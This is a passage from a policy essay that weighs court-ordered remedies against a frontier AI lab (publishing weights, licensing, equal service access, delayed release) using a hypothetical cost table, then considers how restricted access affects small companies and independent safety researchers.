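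As in the earlier example, the frontier model earns $150 million a month for nine months, or $30 million a month once the lab has published it. Suppose that licensing it to five companies would reduce the lab's income to $100 million a month, including royalties, and that equal service access would reduce it to $135 million. If attackers had the weights, they would do an additional $2 billion a year in damage until free models caught up, which would take four to nine months. Each licensee has a 5 percent chance a year of having the weights stolen, and the thief would publish them at once.

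| | Publish now | License to five companies | Equal service access | Publish after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anyone with enough chips gets the model 4 to 9 months early | Five companies get it 4 to 9 months early | Any company can build on it, but the lab remains the supplier | Anyone with enough chips gets it up to 3 months early |
| Expected extra damage | $670 million to $1.5 billion | $30 million to $135 million | Little, if the filters work | Up to $500 million |
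| Lab's lost income | $1,080 million | $450 million | $135 million | $360 million |
| Can the court undo it? | No | Only if every licensee deletes its copies | Yes | Yes, until the release |

Equal service access looks best here. It burdens the lab least, the court can cancel it, and it gives the toolmakers what the lab unlawfully refused them. It does little for the rival labs, but they already have models and mainly need the cloud companies to host those models, which cancelling the contracts allows. The table leaves out the cost of supervision, which would be highest for service access and licences. If the lab kept finding ways to cheat its customers, the court might reasonably decide that licences were worth the extra risk.

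The result depends heavily on how dangerous the model is. If publishing the weights would add only $20 million a year to the damage, immediate publication would cause at most $15 million of harm before free models caught up. The court could then largely ignore safety and ask whether the benefit to competition justified taking more than $1 billion from the lab.

Any of these orders could also require the lab to publish the two-year-old model. The lab would lose very little, but the release would not make up for the exclusion, because free models would have overtaken the old one long before then.

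### Who restricted access leaves out

Vetted licences favour large companies, which can afford guards, secure buildings and inspections. The experience with Bell's patents suggests this is a serious drawback, because most of the gain came from young and small-scale inventors, few of whom could have passed a security inspection.

Supporters of licensing can reply that most small companies would rent the model from a host even if the weights were free. A court could require licensees to serve smaller companies on equal terms. Those companies would still depend on a supplier that might also compete with them, and they could adapt the model only as far as the supplier allowed. Requiring equal access to the service would avoid part of this problem because companies of any size could use it.

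A second objection is that officials would choose the winners. They might choose badly, as the FTC's special rules for IBM suggest, or favour companies with good political connections. The usual answer is to publish the criteria in advance, admit every company that meets them and allow appeals. The Xerox order came close to this by admitting almost anyone. But AI licences need a security standard, and the officials who set it decide who can compete. A lab that argued for level 5 might be sincerely worried about spies, but that standard would also leave it without competitors. Full publication would favour some companies too, since it helps those with plenty of chips more than those without.

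Independent researchers may lose the most if an order stops short of publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", while its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that researchers may need the weights to repeat someone else's test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of AI risk is too young for people to rely on judgments whose evidence they can't see.

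An order could address some of this by reserving access for researchers, having someone other than the lab select them, and protecting their right to publish. Researchers could also work freely on the lab's older model and on other companies' open ones. But a fault might exist only in the newest model, and a researcher nobody had thought to approve couldn't look for it.
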